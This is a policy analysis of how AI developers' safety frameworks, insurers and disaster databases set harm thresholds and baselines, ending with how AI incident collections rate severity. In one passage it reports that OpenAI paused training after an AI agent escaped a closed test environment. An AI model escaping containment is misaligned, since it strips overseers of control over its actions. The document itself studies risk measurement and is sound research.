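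To meet the threshold in the new text, a model must enable work that would otherwise require a leading specialist. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Anthropic's baseline includes whatever help GPT-4 could give, while OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes it. If both companies measured the same model on the same task, Anthropic would find a smaller increase over its baseline. Both baselines exclude later models, so neither company can excuse a new model on the ground that last year's models were just as dangerous.

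### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, a test that involves no comparison with the past. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation and seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

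To meet this threshold, progress must be double the higher of two rates: the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI.

Doubling here means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a baseline year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would produce an 81-fold gain, so the doubled rate is 81-fold in one year. If the fastest sustained rate on record were 12-fold a year, the threshold would rise to 144-fold.

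An exceptional run of progress made without much help from AI can therefore raise the threshold permanently. It is less clear whether Anthropic also leaves AI's contribution out of the expected rate. If it does not, the expected rate could rise as progress accelerates. Suppose the rate of progress grows by half every year and forecasters always expect next year's rate to match the last. The actual rate is then never more than 1.5 times the expected one, so the threshold is never reached, even though after three years progress is nearly 3.4 times as fast as it was at the start (1.5³).

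The February 2026 version used a fixed baseline instead. By Anthropic's account, the threshold was whether AI could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April the company clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling the results. The July version added that a constant or slowing overall rate does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that if other factors slow research as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement, which the company admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under this rule, AI could take over much of the research without meeting the second alternative, and only the test of whether AI can replace the staff would capture the change.

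### Comparisons without a date

Google DeepMind's cybersecurity threshold depends on how much expected harm a model adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* records that the September 2025 version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework compares this harm with a world "without generative AI". This baseline has no year, but it excludes all generative AI, so rival chatbots cannot raise it. The American statutes similarly exclude information from other foundation models. DeepMind does not give a number for "severe", so a reader cannot tell how much additional harm would meet the threshold.

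Amazon's baseline is more likely to move when other companies release models. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which compares company policies, Amazon counts a model as critical if it gives a moderately skilled attacker material help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Those tools include other companies' publicly available models, unless Amazon interprets the phrase more narrowly. The first model with a dangerous ability would therefore cross the threshold, but a second with the same ability might not if the first was already publicly available.

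Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework raises the same difficulty. Its highest level concerns models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and if two models offer the same help, neither does so uniquely. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own five criteria, but OpenAI added 2021 as an example date for "existing tools".

### From absolute to marginal risk

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models at acceptable levels whatever other developers did, which is more than any of these comparisons require. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone.

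Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason, since the risk to society depends on all developers together. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

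Anthropic kept some constraints. In its regular risk reports, it must still assess absolute risk and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It makes the same promise for cases where all its relevant competitors can show strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

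These conditions are hard to meet when several laboratories are close together and publish little about their safeguards. Anthropic also decides for itself whether they apply. Williams and colleagues' objection that one company's lapse gives the others grounds to follow applies here too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds a more specific complaint about cyberattacks. Anthropic's older policy had listed them as a possible danger without setting a threshold, and the February version removed the category. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at simulated network attacks, but only GPT-5.5 was covered by a formal threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, but its policy did not require them.

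### How small increases compound

When a baseline follows the market, small permitted increases in risk can compound. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a percentage limit, but suppose a rule lets each new release add up to 10 per cent to the risk from everything already available. If the risk starts at *R*₀ and every release adds the full 10 per cent, the risk after *n* releases is *R*₀ × 1.1ⁿ.

| Releases | Risk, starting from 100 | Increase over previous release | Increase over starting year |
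| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 314 | 10% | 214% |

Twelve releases that each add 10 per cent to the current risk multiply it by about 3.1, even though each complies with the rule. If the starting figure is 100 deaths a year, the first release adds 10 and the twelfth adds about 29. With several companies each releasing a few models a year, twelve releases could take less than a year. A frozen-year baseline would show the whole rise, and a limit of 50 per cent above the starting year would block the fifth release, which would bring the total to 161 deaths a year.

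Real releases need not follow this pattern, because some add no risk and better defences can reduce the total. The calculation shows what the rule permits and does not predict what companies will do.

The case for marginal risk concerns one company's decision about whether to release a model. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model has raised expected deaths from 100 a year to 150, and a careful company's model would add 2 more. Withholding that model would prevent 2 expected deaths a year but not the other 150, and the company may give up research, revenue and influence that could have saved more lives. The argument holds only if the rival would behave the same way regardless. If a pause would lead competitors or governments to act, the careful company's choice affects far more than two deaths.

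*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company called the resulting competitive disadvantage "real". A company's own account of its sacrifices is weak evidence, and this one doesn't establish whether total risk fell.

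A developer can use both baselines. It can decide whether to release a model based on how much the release would change the risk, and publish the total increase in risk since a fixed year so that others can see the cumulative effect of such decisions. Anthropic's rules for risk reports partly provide for this, since they require an assessment of absolute risk, but they don't set a year from which to measure the change.

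### A common floor

One way to solve the collective action problem is to set a minimum that applies to everyone. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, proposes shared minimums that companies could exceed. For cyberattacks, it converts each company's wording into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, it multiplies the number of attempts (*N*) by the probability of success (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*), then subtracts the same product for a world without AI.

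The baseline is $500 billion a year in damage from cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under the paper's assumptions, open commercial access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. Most of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, but about $18 billion would remain without them. Both estimates far exceed the paper's $1 billion reference point, though that figure comes from American law and applies to a single incident rather than a year's total. Many of the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. The baseline comes from an estimate made in early 2026, so it presumably includes some crime that AI had already made easier.

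On these figures, even a 10 per cent allowance over the baseline would permit $50 billion of extra damage a year, fifty times the reference point.

The proposed floor does not depend on the dollar estimates. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, within a fixed computing budget, at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had done this. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Past results are used only to set the floor, which stays fixed however many later models cross it.

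The proposal's statistical rule would let one lucky attempt decide the matter, which it is meant to prevent. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval, calculated by the Clopper–Pearson method, to be above zero, but with that method any success puts it above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level. Requiring the lower end to exceed, say, 2 per cent would solve the problem, but the choice of that number would need to be justified.

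The researchers found too little evidence to propose a floor for biological weapons. For AI research, they suggest measuring the past trend and checking whether a new model breaks it. The result again depends on whether analysts freeze the trend or update it with each release. No one could enforce the floors yet. California, for example, can penalise developers for departing from their own frameworks, but not for missing an industry-wide standard.

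### Limits that rise with safeguards

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Unlike a worst-so-far threshold, which rises after something terrible happens, these limits would rise because someone had shown that the next step was safe.

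However, the comparison with people introduces a moving baseline. If human abilities include what people can do with AI assistance, better AI raises the baseline along with the abilities of the system being tested. OpenAI has also not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

OpenAI favours perplexity as a shared measure, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that the field needs better measures and considers perplexity a good candidate for one.

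Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warns a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of that stage, and that they could meanwhile find better ways to train models. As an example of what the measure misses, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement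 learning.

A fixed limit on perplexity would become looser over time, because newer models are more capable than older ones with the same perplexity. Inflation, by contrast, makes a fixed monetary damage threshold stricter. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models with public weights, capability at the same perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent of the frontier rate. If the same holds for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

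Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a perplexity limit worth having, though weaker than other ways to slow development. They warn that developers could game the measure. For example, a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but it would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was. They think a perplexity limit could be one part of a larger set of rules. Pachocki's own proposal likewise refers to "perplexity and other measurements", but leaves the others to be chosen.

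## How insurers and disaster databases set and update thresholds

Insurers and disaster researchers have used harm thresholds for far longer than AI developers have. The American insurance industry's loss-reporting service dates from 1949. Since then, US prices have risen more than thirteenfold, the world's population has more than tripled, and disasters have repeatedly set new records for losses. Some of the organisations that keep the main disaster databases adjust their thresholds for inflation, but none adjusts for population or raises its entry threshold because a worse disaster has occurred.

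### EM-DAT: ten deaths or a hundred people affected

Under the *Entry Criteria* of EM-DAT, the University of Louvain's database, an event qualifies if it leaves at least ten people dead or missing, affects at least 100 people, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international help. None of the criteria is based on financial loss. Staff publish a record once two sources confirm that the event meets one of them. An archived copy of EM-DAT's *Frequently asked questions* shows the same criteria in January 2017, and they did not change after an earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey and Syria in 2023.

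Governments can still shift the practical threshold, because they decide when to declare an emergency. A country that has grown used to floods may stop declaring an emergency for each one, and some floods would then drop out of the database even though EM-DAT's criteria had not changed. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* similarly objects that a period of emergency is typically defined politically. It also calls the thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected arbitrary. If lightning killed nine people in a village of 90 and the neighbours coped without outside help, EM-DAT would not record the event, even though it killed a tenth of the population.

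A secondary rule, meant mainly for old events that lack figures, does compare events with the past. It lets staff include an event because it was "the worst disaster in a country or region". This is the closest any entry rule in these databases comes to a worst-so-far threshold, but it can only add events, not exclude them. If a flood in 1910 entered as the worst in its region, a much milder flood in 2027 that kills twelve people still qualifies.

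Changes in reporting have affected EM-DAT's counts more visibly than any change in its criteria. The number of recorded disasters rises steeply from the 1960s, when the US government set up the office that began compiling the data, and better communications kept it rising. EM-DAT's documentation therefore strongly recommends excluding data from before 2000 when studying trends. Staff also enter cautious figures when reports are vague, such as 2,000 when a source mentions only "thousands" of people affected, according to Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues in *EM-DAT* (2025).

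### Property Claim Services: three levels since 1949

Property Claim Services (PCS), a unit of the data company Verisk, gives each American catastrophe a serial number and estimates the insured loss. Insurers use the estimates to set reserves, and some reinsurance contracts pay out according to them. Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS* (2022) gives the threshold for a catastrophe as $25 million of damage, with a significant number of policyholders and insurers affected.

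PCS raised its limit from $1 million to $5 million in 1982, and to $25 million in 1997. US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds between 1982 and 1997, so inflation alone would have justified a limit of only about $8 million. The 1997 increase does not look like a response to a record loss either, since PCS had kept the $5 million limit for more than four years after Hurricane Andrew broke the record for insured losses in 1992. Growth in insured property and the labour of surveying insurers after every modest storm are more likely reasons, but Verisk's guide gives neither the history of the limit nor an explanation.

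The limit was still $25 million when Kerney (2013) presented the service to actuaries in *Catastrophe Claims*, and it has not changed since. Prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so PCS now assigns numbers to storms half as damaging, in real terms, as the smallest it would have numbered then. Researchers have to correct for this themselves. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) adjusts older losses for inflation and then discards those below $25 million. *Black swans or dragon kings* (2011) instead uses every event since 1990 with losses above $5 million, unadjusted for inflation. Two careful studies of the same records can therefore disagree about the number of catastrophes.

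PCS's other limits give better evidence that workload matters. For large American events, PCS surveys insurers repeatedly until the estimate settles. According to the guide, the level at which these extra surveys generally begin would rise from $250 million to $400 million in 2023, although a Verisk product page still gives the lower figure. In Japan, where PCS uses a lighter method that depends on a panel of companies, an event must cause $2 billion of insured losses to count. PCS was looking for ways to lower that limit across the region, which suggests that a threshold can come down when an organisation becomes able to handle more cases.

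In 2005, PCS set its threshold for terrorism in the United States at $5 million because a federal law on terrorism insurance already used that figure (Verisk, 2005). Its later worldwide terrorism service uses a $25 million threshold. PCS examined the 2019 attacks in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, but did not list them because the insured loss was below that threshold. A monetary threshold, especially one based on insured losses, can miss a massacre in a place where few people buy insurance.

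### Swiss Re: money limits that rise every year

Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), avoids that gap by setting limits for both financial losses and casualties. Its *sigma* reports include any event that passes at least one of seven limits. The table compares the limits in Swiss Re's review of 2010 with those in its *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026).

| Limit | 2010 | 2025 | Change |
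| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insured loss, maritime disasters | $17.4m | $27.4m | +57% |
| Insured loss, aviation | $34.8m | $54.9m | +58% |
| Insured loss, other | $43.3m | $68.1m | +57% |
| Total economic loss | $86.5m | $136.3m | +58% |
| Dead or missing | 20 | 20 | none |
| Injured | 50 | 50 | none |
| Homeless | 2,000 | 2,000 | none |

The four money limits rose by almost exactly the same proportion, as they would under a common formula. If the company had reset its limits after bad events, some would have risen much more than others. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 caused $40 billion of insured losses, by far the most for any wildfire, yet the limit that covers wildfires rose by about the same proportion as those for ships and aircraft. Swiss Re adjusts past losses using the US Consumer Price Index, which rose by about 48 per cent over the same fifteen years, so the limits have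 risen somewhat faster than consumer prices.

Swiss Re uses a moving baseline to judge whole years. It calls a year a "peak loss year" if insured losses from natural catastrophes exceed the long-term trend by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how much yearly losses usually vary. Five years between 1995 and 2024 qualified, most recently 2017. The trend grows by 5 to 7 per cent a year after inflation and was $140 billion in 2025. Actual losses that year were $107 billion, which was high by historical standards but below the trend, so Swiss Re could describe the year as relatively benign.

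Swiss Re puts the trend in annual losses at $148 billion for 2026 and $186 billion for 2030, so a loss of $160 billion would be above the trend in 2026 and well below it in 2030. Analysts fit the trend to past losses, so a terrible year also raises the baseline. This is reasonable for an insurer deciding how much capital to hold, because the insurer needs to know whether a year was worse than expected, but it would be a poor test of how bad the year was for the people who lived through it.

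### A billion dollars, with and without inflation

The best-known money threshold in disaster statistics is the $1 billion in losses that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) required for its list of weather and climate disasters. NOAA adjusted losses for consumer prices. Without that adjustment, inflation would have added disasters to the list even if the weather and the damage had stayed the same.

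Suppose prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the limit stays at $1 billion. After 20 years, prices are 1.03²⁰ = 1.806 times as high, so a disaster that would have cost $1 billion ÷ 1.806, or about $554 million, in year 0 now reaches the limit. The number of extra events depends on how common medium-sized disasters are. The table is based on a common pattern, in which halving the limit doubles the number of events, and starts from ten events a year.

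| Year | Real value of the $1 billion limit, in year 0 prices | Disasters counted per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 |
| 10 | $744 million | 13 |
| 20 | $554 million | 18 |
| 30 | $412 million | 24 |

The same storms hit the same buildings throughout. An indexed limit would reach $1.81 billion in year 20, and the count would still be ten disasters. Any future count of AI incidents above the unindexed billion-dollar limits in American state law would show the same artificial growth.

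NOAA adjusts the costs of past disasters for inflation, so a storm that cost $350 million in 1985 belongs on the list because it would have cost just over $1 billion at 2024 prices. FOX Weather's *Billion-dollar disaster database gets new life with Climate Central* reports an increase from about three events a year in the 1980s to nearly 20 a year in the last decade. Because of NOAA's adjustment, inflation does not explain that increase.

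The limit also leaves smaller losses unrecorded. *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (2026) uses the list to study severe storms over 45 years. For five of those years, the only available figure is "less than $1 billion", so the analysis needs statistical methods for incomplete data. Anyone who records only the largest AI incidents will face the same problem when they later want to know how often smaller incidents grow into larger ones.

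On 8 May 2025, NOAA announced that it would retire its list of billion-dollar disasters and add nothing after 2024 (*Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters*, 2025). The official reasons were "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes" (CBS News, *NOAA ending its "billion-dollar disasters" database*). Climate Central (2025), a non-profit, relaunched the database that October. It had hired Adam Smith, who used to produce the list at NOAA, and ABC 17 News reports that he brought the methodology with him. Climate Central counted nearly two dozen billion-dollar disasters in 2025, with at least 276 deaths and $115 billion in damage (The Pulse of NH, *The US experienced nearly two dozen billion-dollar weather and climate disasters*).

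EM-DAT had lost its main American funding three months before NOAA's announcement. Neither database changed its threshold as a result, but a threshold is of little use if nobody is paid to apply it. NOAA's series survived largely because one experienced person continued it at another employer.

### Should the limit also rise with wealth?

Adjusting disaster losses for consumer prices accounts for only part of what has changed since 1980, because there are also more houses and they hold more expensive things. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, argues that a rising count of billion-dollar disasters misleads the public unless analysts also adjust for this growth. He favours "normalised" losses, which estimate what each past storm would cost if it struck today's buildings. NOAA defended its list as a measure of what disasters cost, and acknowledged that growth in population and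 property was an important cause of the increase.

Suppose a storm in 1985 destroyed 2,000 houses worth $200,000 each at today's prices, for a loss of $400 million. By 2025 more houses have been built on the coast, and an identical storm destroys 5,000 of the same value, for a loss of $1 billion. If losses are adjusted only for prices, only the second storm makes the list. Normalisation also adjusts for the growth in housing, which puts both losses at $1 billion. The normalised figures are better for comparing the strength of the storms but worse for comparing harm, because they don't reflect the 3,000 additional households that lost their homes in the second storm.

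Swiss Re's figures support parts of each position. It attributes more than 80 per cent of the worldwide rise in insured losses from weather to growth in exposure, the property in harm's way. But losses from North American wildfires and from severe thunderstorms in Europe have grown twice as fast as exposure, so growth in property cannot fully explain them. Swiss Re's *Europe in the spotlight as global economic losses from natural catastrophes* adds that insured losses have more than doubled relative to GDP in 30 years. Wider insurance weakens this as evidence of worsening disasters, because the insured share of losses rose from 23 per cent to over 40 per cent in about the same period, which would by itself multiply insured losses by 1.7.

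Normalised losses may stay flat even as the weather gets worse, because stronger buildings and better warnings ought to reduce losses over time.

Growth in AI use can raise total harm just as growth in property can raise disaster losses. If a product causes 10 deaths among a million users in one year and 100 deaths among ten million in a later year, the death rate is the same but 90 more people have died. A threshold that rose in proportion to the number of users would treat the two years alike. It is sounder to keep the harm threshold fixed and publish the rate of harm per user beside it, so that readers can see whether harm rose because the product became more dangerous or because more people used it.

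### The Sendai baseline

Governments have also compared whole periods with one another. The Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, adopted at a UN conference in 2015, aims for fewer disaster deaths and fewer people affected by disasters per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 than in 2005–2015. It also aims to reduce direct economic losses as a share of world GDP, a measure that adjusts for growing wealth much as Pielke recommends.

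The first two targets work like a frozen-year baseline, but use an average over eleven years. Nothing that happened after 2015 can raise the baseline, so a very bad decade will count as a failure. The choice of years matters because disaster deaths are concentrated in a few events. The Indian Ocean tsunami struck in December 2004, and EM-DAT records about 226,000 earthquake deaths in Asia that year. Had the baseline run from 2004 to 2014, its average would have been higher by roughly 20,000 deaths a year, making the target easier to meet. The baseline does include the 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed a similar number of people, so part of any improvement since then may only reflect the absence of another earthquake that deadly.

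### A scale for cyber events

Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more than storms do, but the organisations that rate them have shorter records. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body backed by the insurance industry, began operating publicly in February 2025. It rates events from 1 to 5 by their total cost and the share of British organisations affected, and generally considers only events likely to cost more than £100 million.

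In June 2025 the Cyber Monitoring Centre rated that spring's attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as a single Category 2 event, costing between £270 million and £440 million. In October it rated the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover as Category 3. That attack cost an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, and the Centre thought it was probably the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK.

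The Jaguar Land Rover attack set a new record but fell in the middle of the scale, with two categories still empty above it, because the designers had defined the upper categories before any event reached them. If another pair of retailers suffered the same losses next year, the event would again be Category 2. Under a worst-so-far threshold it would not count, since it would cost less than a quarter of what the Jaguar Land Rover attack did.

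PCS uses a simpler test for cyber catastrophes, an expected insured loss of at least $250 million worldwide. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, gives insured losses of about $3 billion for NotPetya and $60 million for WannaCry, both cyberattacks in 2017. NotPetya's losses were about twelve times the threshold, while WannaCry fell below it despite forcing British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

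For AI, the more useful part of PCS's definition is its rule for what counts as one event. PCS combines related losses if they share "a common source, cause, scenario, or mechanism" and affect more than one insurer and more than one customer. The definition also covers accidents. A thousand AI thefts of $2 million each might all fall below California's single-incident limit, but PCS could treat them as one event of up to $2 billion, depending on how much of the loss was insured. PCS alone makes that judgement, so decisions are quick, but outsiders can't be sure how it will treat borderline cases.

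### What AI policies cover and exclude

Insurers fear this kind of accumulation. In November 2025, an executive at the broker Aon said the industry could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that triggered 10,000 losses at once. One response has been to refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, drafted by Verisk, to general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies such as directors' liability, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

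These exclusions contain no harm threshold. They depend only on what caused the harm, so a claim for $500 and a claim for $500 million are both excluded. An insurer's records will therefore include few AI losses, however many its customers suffer. Anyone who later tries to set a threshold from insured losses will be using a history that omits the relevant events.

Other insurers cover AI failures and have to define what counts as one. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering such a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It pays out when a system performs worse than it did at the initial assessment, for instance if its share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 per cent. An ordinary chatbot mistake is not enough for a claim.

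The baseline here is the product's own past performance. That suits an insurer, which prices the policy on the quality it observed and wants to pay only for deterioration. But a chatbot that has always been right 85 per cent of the time never meets the condition for a payout, even though it makes as many errors, 15,000 in every 100,000 answers, as one that declined to that level. If the insurer measures performance afresh at each renewal, a slow decline could also fail to meet the condition.

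### Why insurers imagine disasters that have not happened

A short record is unlikely to include the most extreme losses. Insurers often plan for a loss so large that it has a 1 in 250 chance of occurring in any year. PCS's cyber data go back to 2013. If the risk had been constant, the chance of no such loss in thirteen years would be (249/250)¹³, or about 95 per cent. The worst cyber loss on record is therefore very probably smaller than the loss insurers need to prepare for. General-purpose AI has an even shorter history, and current systems differ greatly from the earliest ones.

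Long records can also mislead. No major hurricane made landfall in the United States between 2006 and 2016, so a rolling ten-year baseline set at the end of that period would have contained none. The following year was the costliest of the decade for insurers. Similarly, when PCS expanded into Turkey, its historical losses for the country were all from earthquakes and floods, but the first three events it then recorded were from terrorism and hail.

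Insurers deal with this by simulating events. For hurricanes and earthquakes, Swiss Re's models use physics and past observations to generate many plausible disasters, then calculate the damage to today's buildings. For cyberattacks, analysts often write scenarios by hand, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and estimate who would lose money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* compares estimates of extreme cyber losses from scenarios and historical data, and suggests that they may differ by no more than a factor of ten after adjusting for differences in what they measure. That is respectable agreement for a young field, but it could still mean that one insurer prepares for $10 billion in losses and another for $100 billion.

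The study also notes that NotPetya, WannaCry and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, did not disrupt the market, and concludes that insurers' prices had broadly accounted for such events. This is good evidence that insurers can price losses of a few billion dollars, but much weaker evidence that they can price a loss ten times as large, for which they still rely almost entirely on scenarios.

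## Identifying the worst AI incident so far

Anyone applying a worst-so-far threshold has to decide which past event was the worst. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre can do this for British cyberattacks because it estimates the financial cost of every large event it rates. No organisation does the same for AI. Three public collections of AI incidents come closest, but they don't establish which incident was the worst. The answer depends on the type of harm, the definition of AI and the standard of proof.

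### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm, to people, property or the environment, in which an AI system is implicated. Editors look for a specific event and ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a dangerous robot malfunction counts if a worker cuts the power just in time, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

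The editors of the AI Incident Database do not check every allegation, and they include fairly minor harms. Incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, and recent entries included an AI note-taker that added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. In an older set of ratings, described in the database's *CSETv0*, pairs of human annotators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rated 46 incidents negligible and six severe.

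The rules for admitting incidents also change. The AI Incident Database uses a growing set of rules, which it calls "adaptive criteria", because no clear line separates AI from other algorithms. An event that editors rejected in 2021 might therefore qualify today, and an incident could become the worst on record because of a new rule.

The OECD's monitor relies entirely on news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models classify about 1,000 AI-related news events a day as incidents, hazards or neither. They keep between 10 and 30 a day, as the OECD gives two different figures. Another model then writes a summary and rates the severity. Because hazards include events that could plausibly lead to harm, the total is a poor measure of how many people AI has hurt.

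The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A company called Arcola AI runs the database's reports through a language model, which classifies each incident and rates its severity. Any incident missing from the database is therefore missing from the tracker too.

### Thirteen kinds of harm and five levels

The tracker rates every incident separately for each of 13 kinds of harm. Ten come from CSET's earlier work and cover physical injury and death, lost money, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, toxic or malicious material, unequal treatment of different groups, and harm to privacy, civil rights or democratic norms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

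Each rating runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, defined the levels as follows for a survey of experts. The tracker's current wording may differ.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
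| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

These levels are so broad that they suit a dashboard better than a record of the worst incident so far. Once one event has reached level 4 for physical harm, only an event that kills more than a million people can exceed it. A later disaster that killed 500,000 people would not cross a worst-so-far threshold based on these levels. The definitions also assign no level to a loss of $50 billion.

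The severity ratings are also rough. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, jointly decided ratings at least that well, but this is a low standard because the experts had agreed so little with each other. Earlier spot checks in Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and an error of one point is enough to create a false record or hide a real one.

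### The worst case by deaths

The largest well-documented toll is 346 deaths, from two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Investigators established the software's part beyond serious doubt, though they also blamed design, training and maintenance. Many people would not call the software AI, because it followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the tracker apparently includes the case. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) reproduces the tracker's entry for a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, with a physical harm rating of 4.

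The leading candidate among systems that do learn from data is military. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. In *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, Frankel (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. A UN mission put the death toll at 157. Bloomberg reported that Maven, the US military's AI targeting system, had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

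It is still unclear how much of this harm to attribute to AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The headline of Erfan's (2026) newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, puts the blame on AI, but the newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's findings also lists outdated intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts. Human analysts using the same outdated intelligence might have chosen the same target. If so, the strike would fail the database's but-for test, although AI may have left analysts less time to notice the mistake.

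Other military cases could be far worse. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants. Nobody has published a reliable count of the deaths that followed from Lavender's output, so the case cannot be used as the baseline even if the report is accurate.

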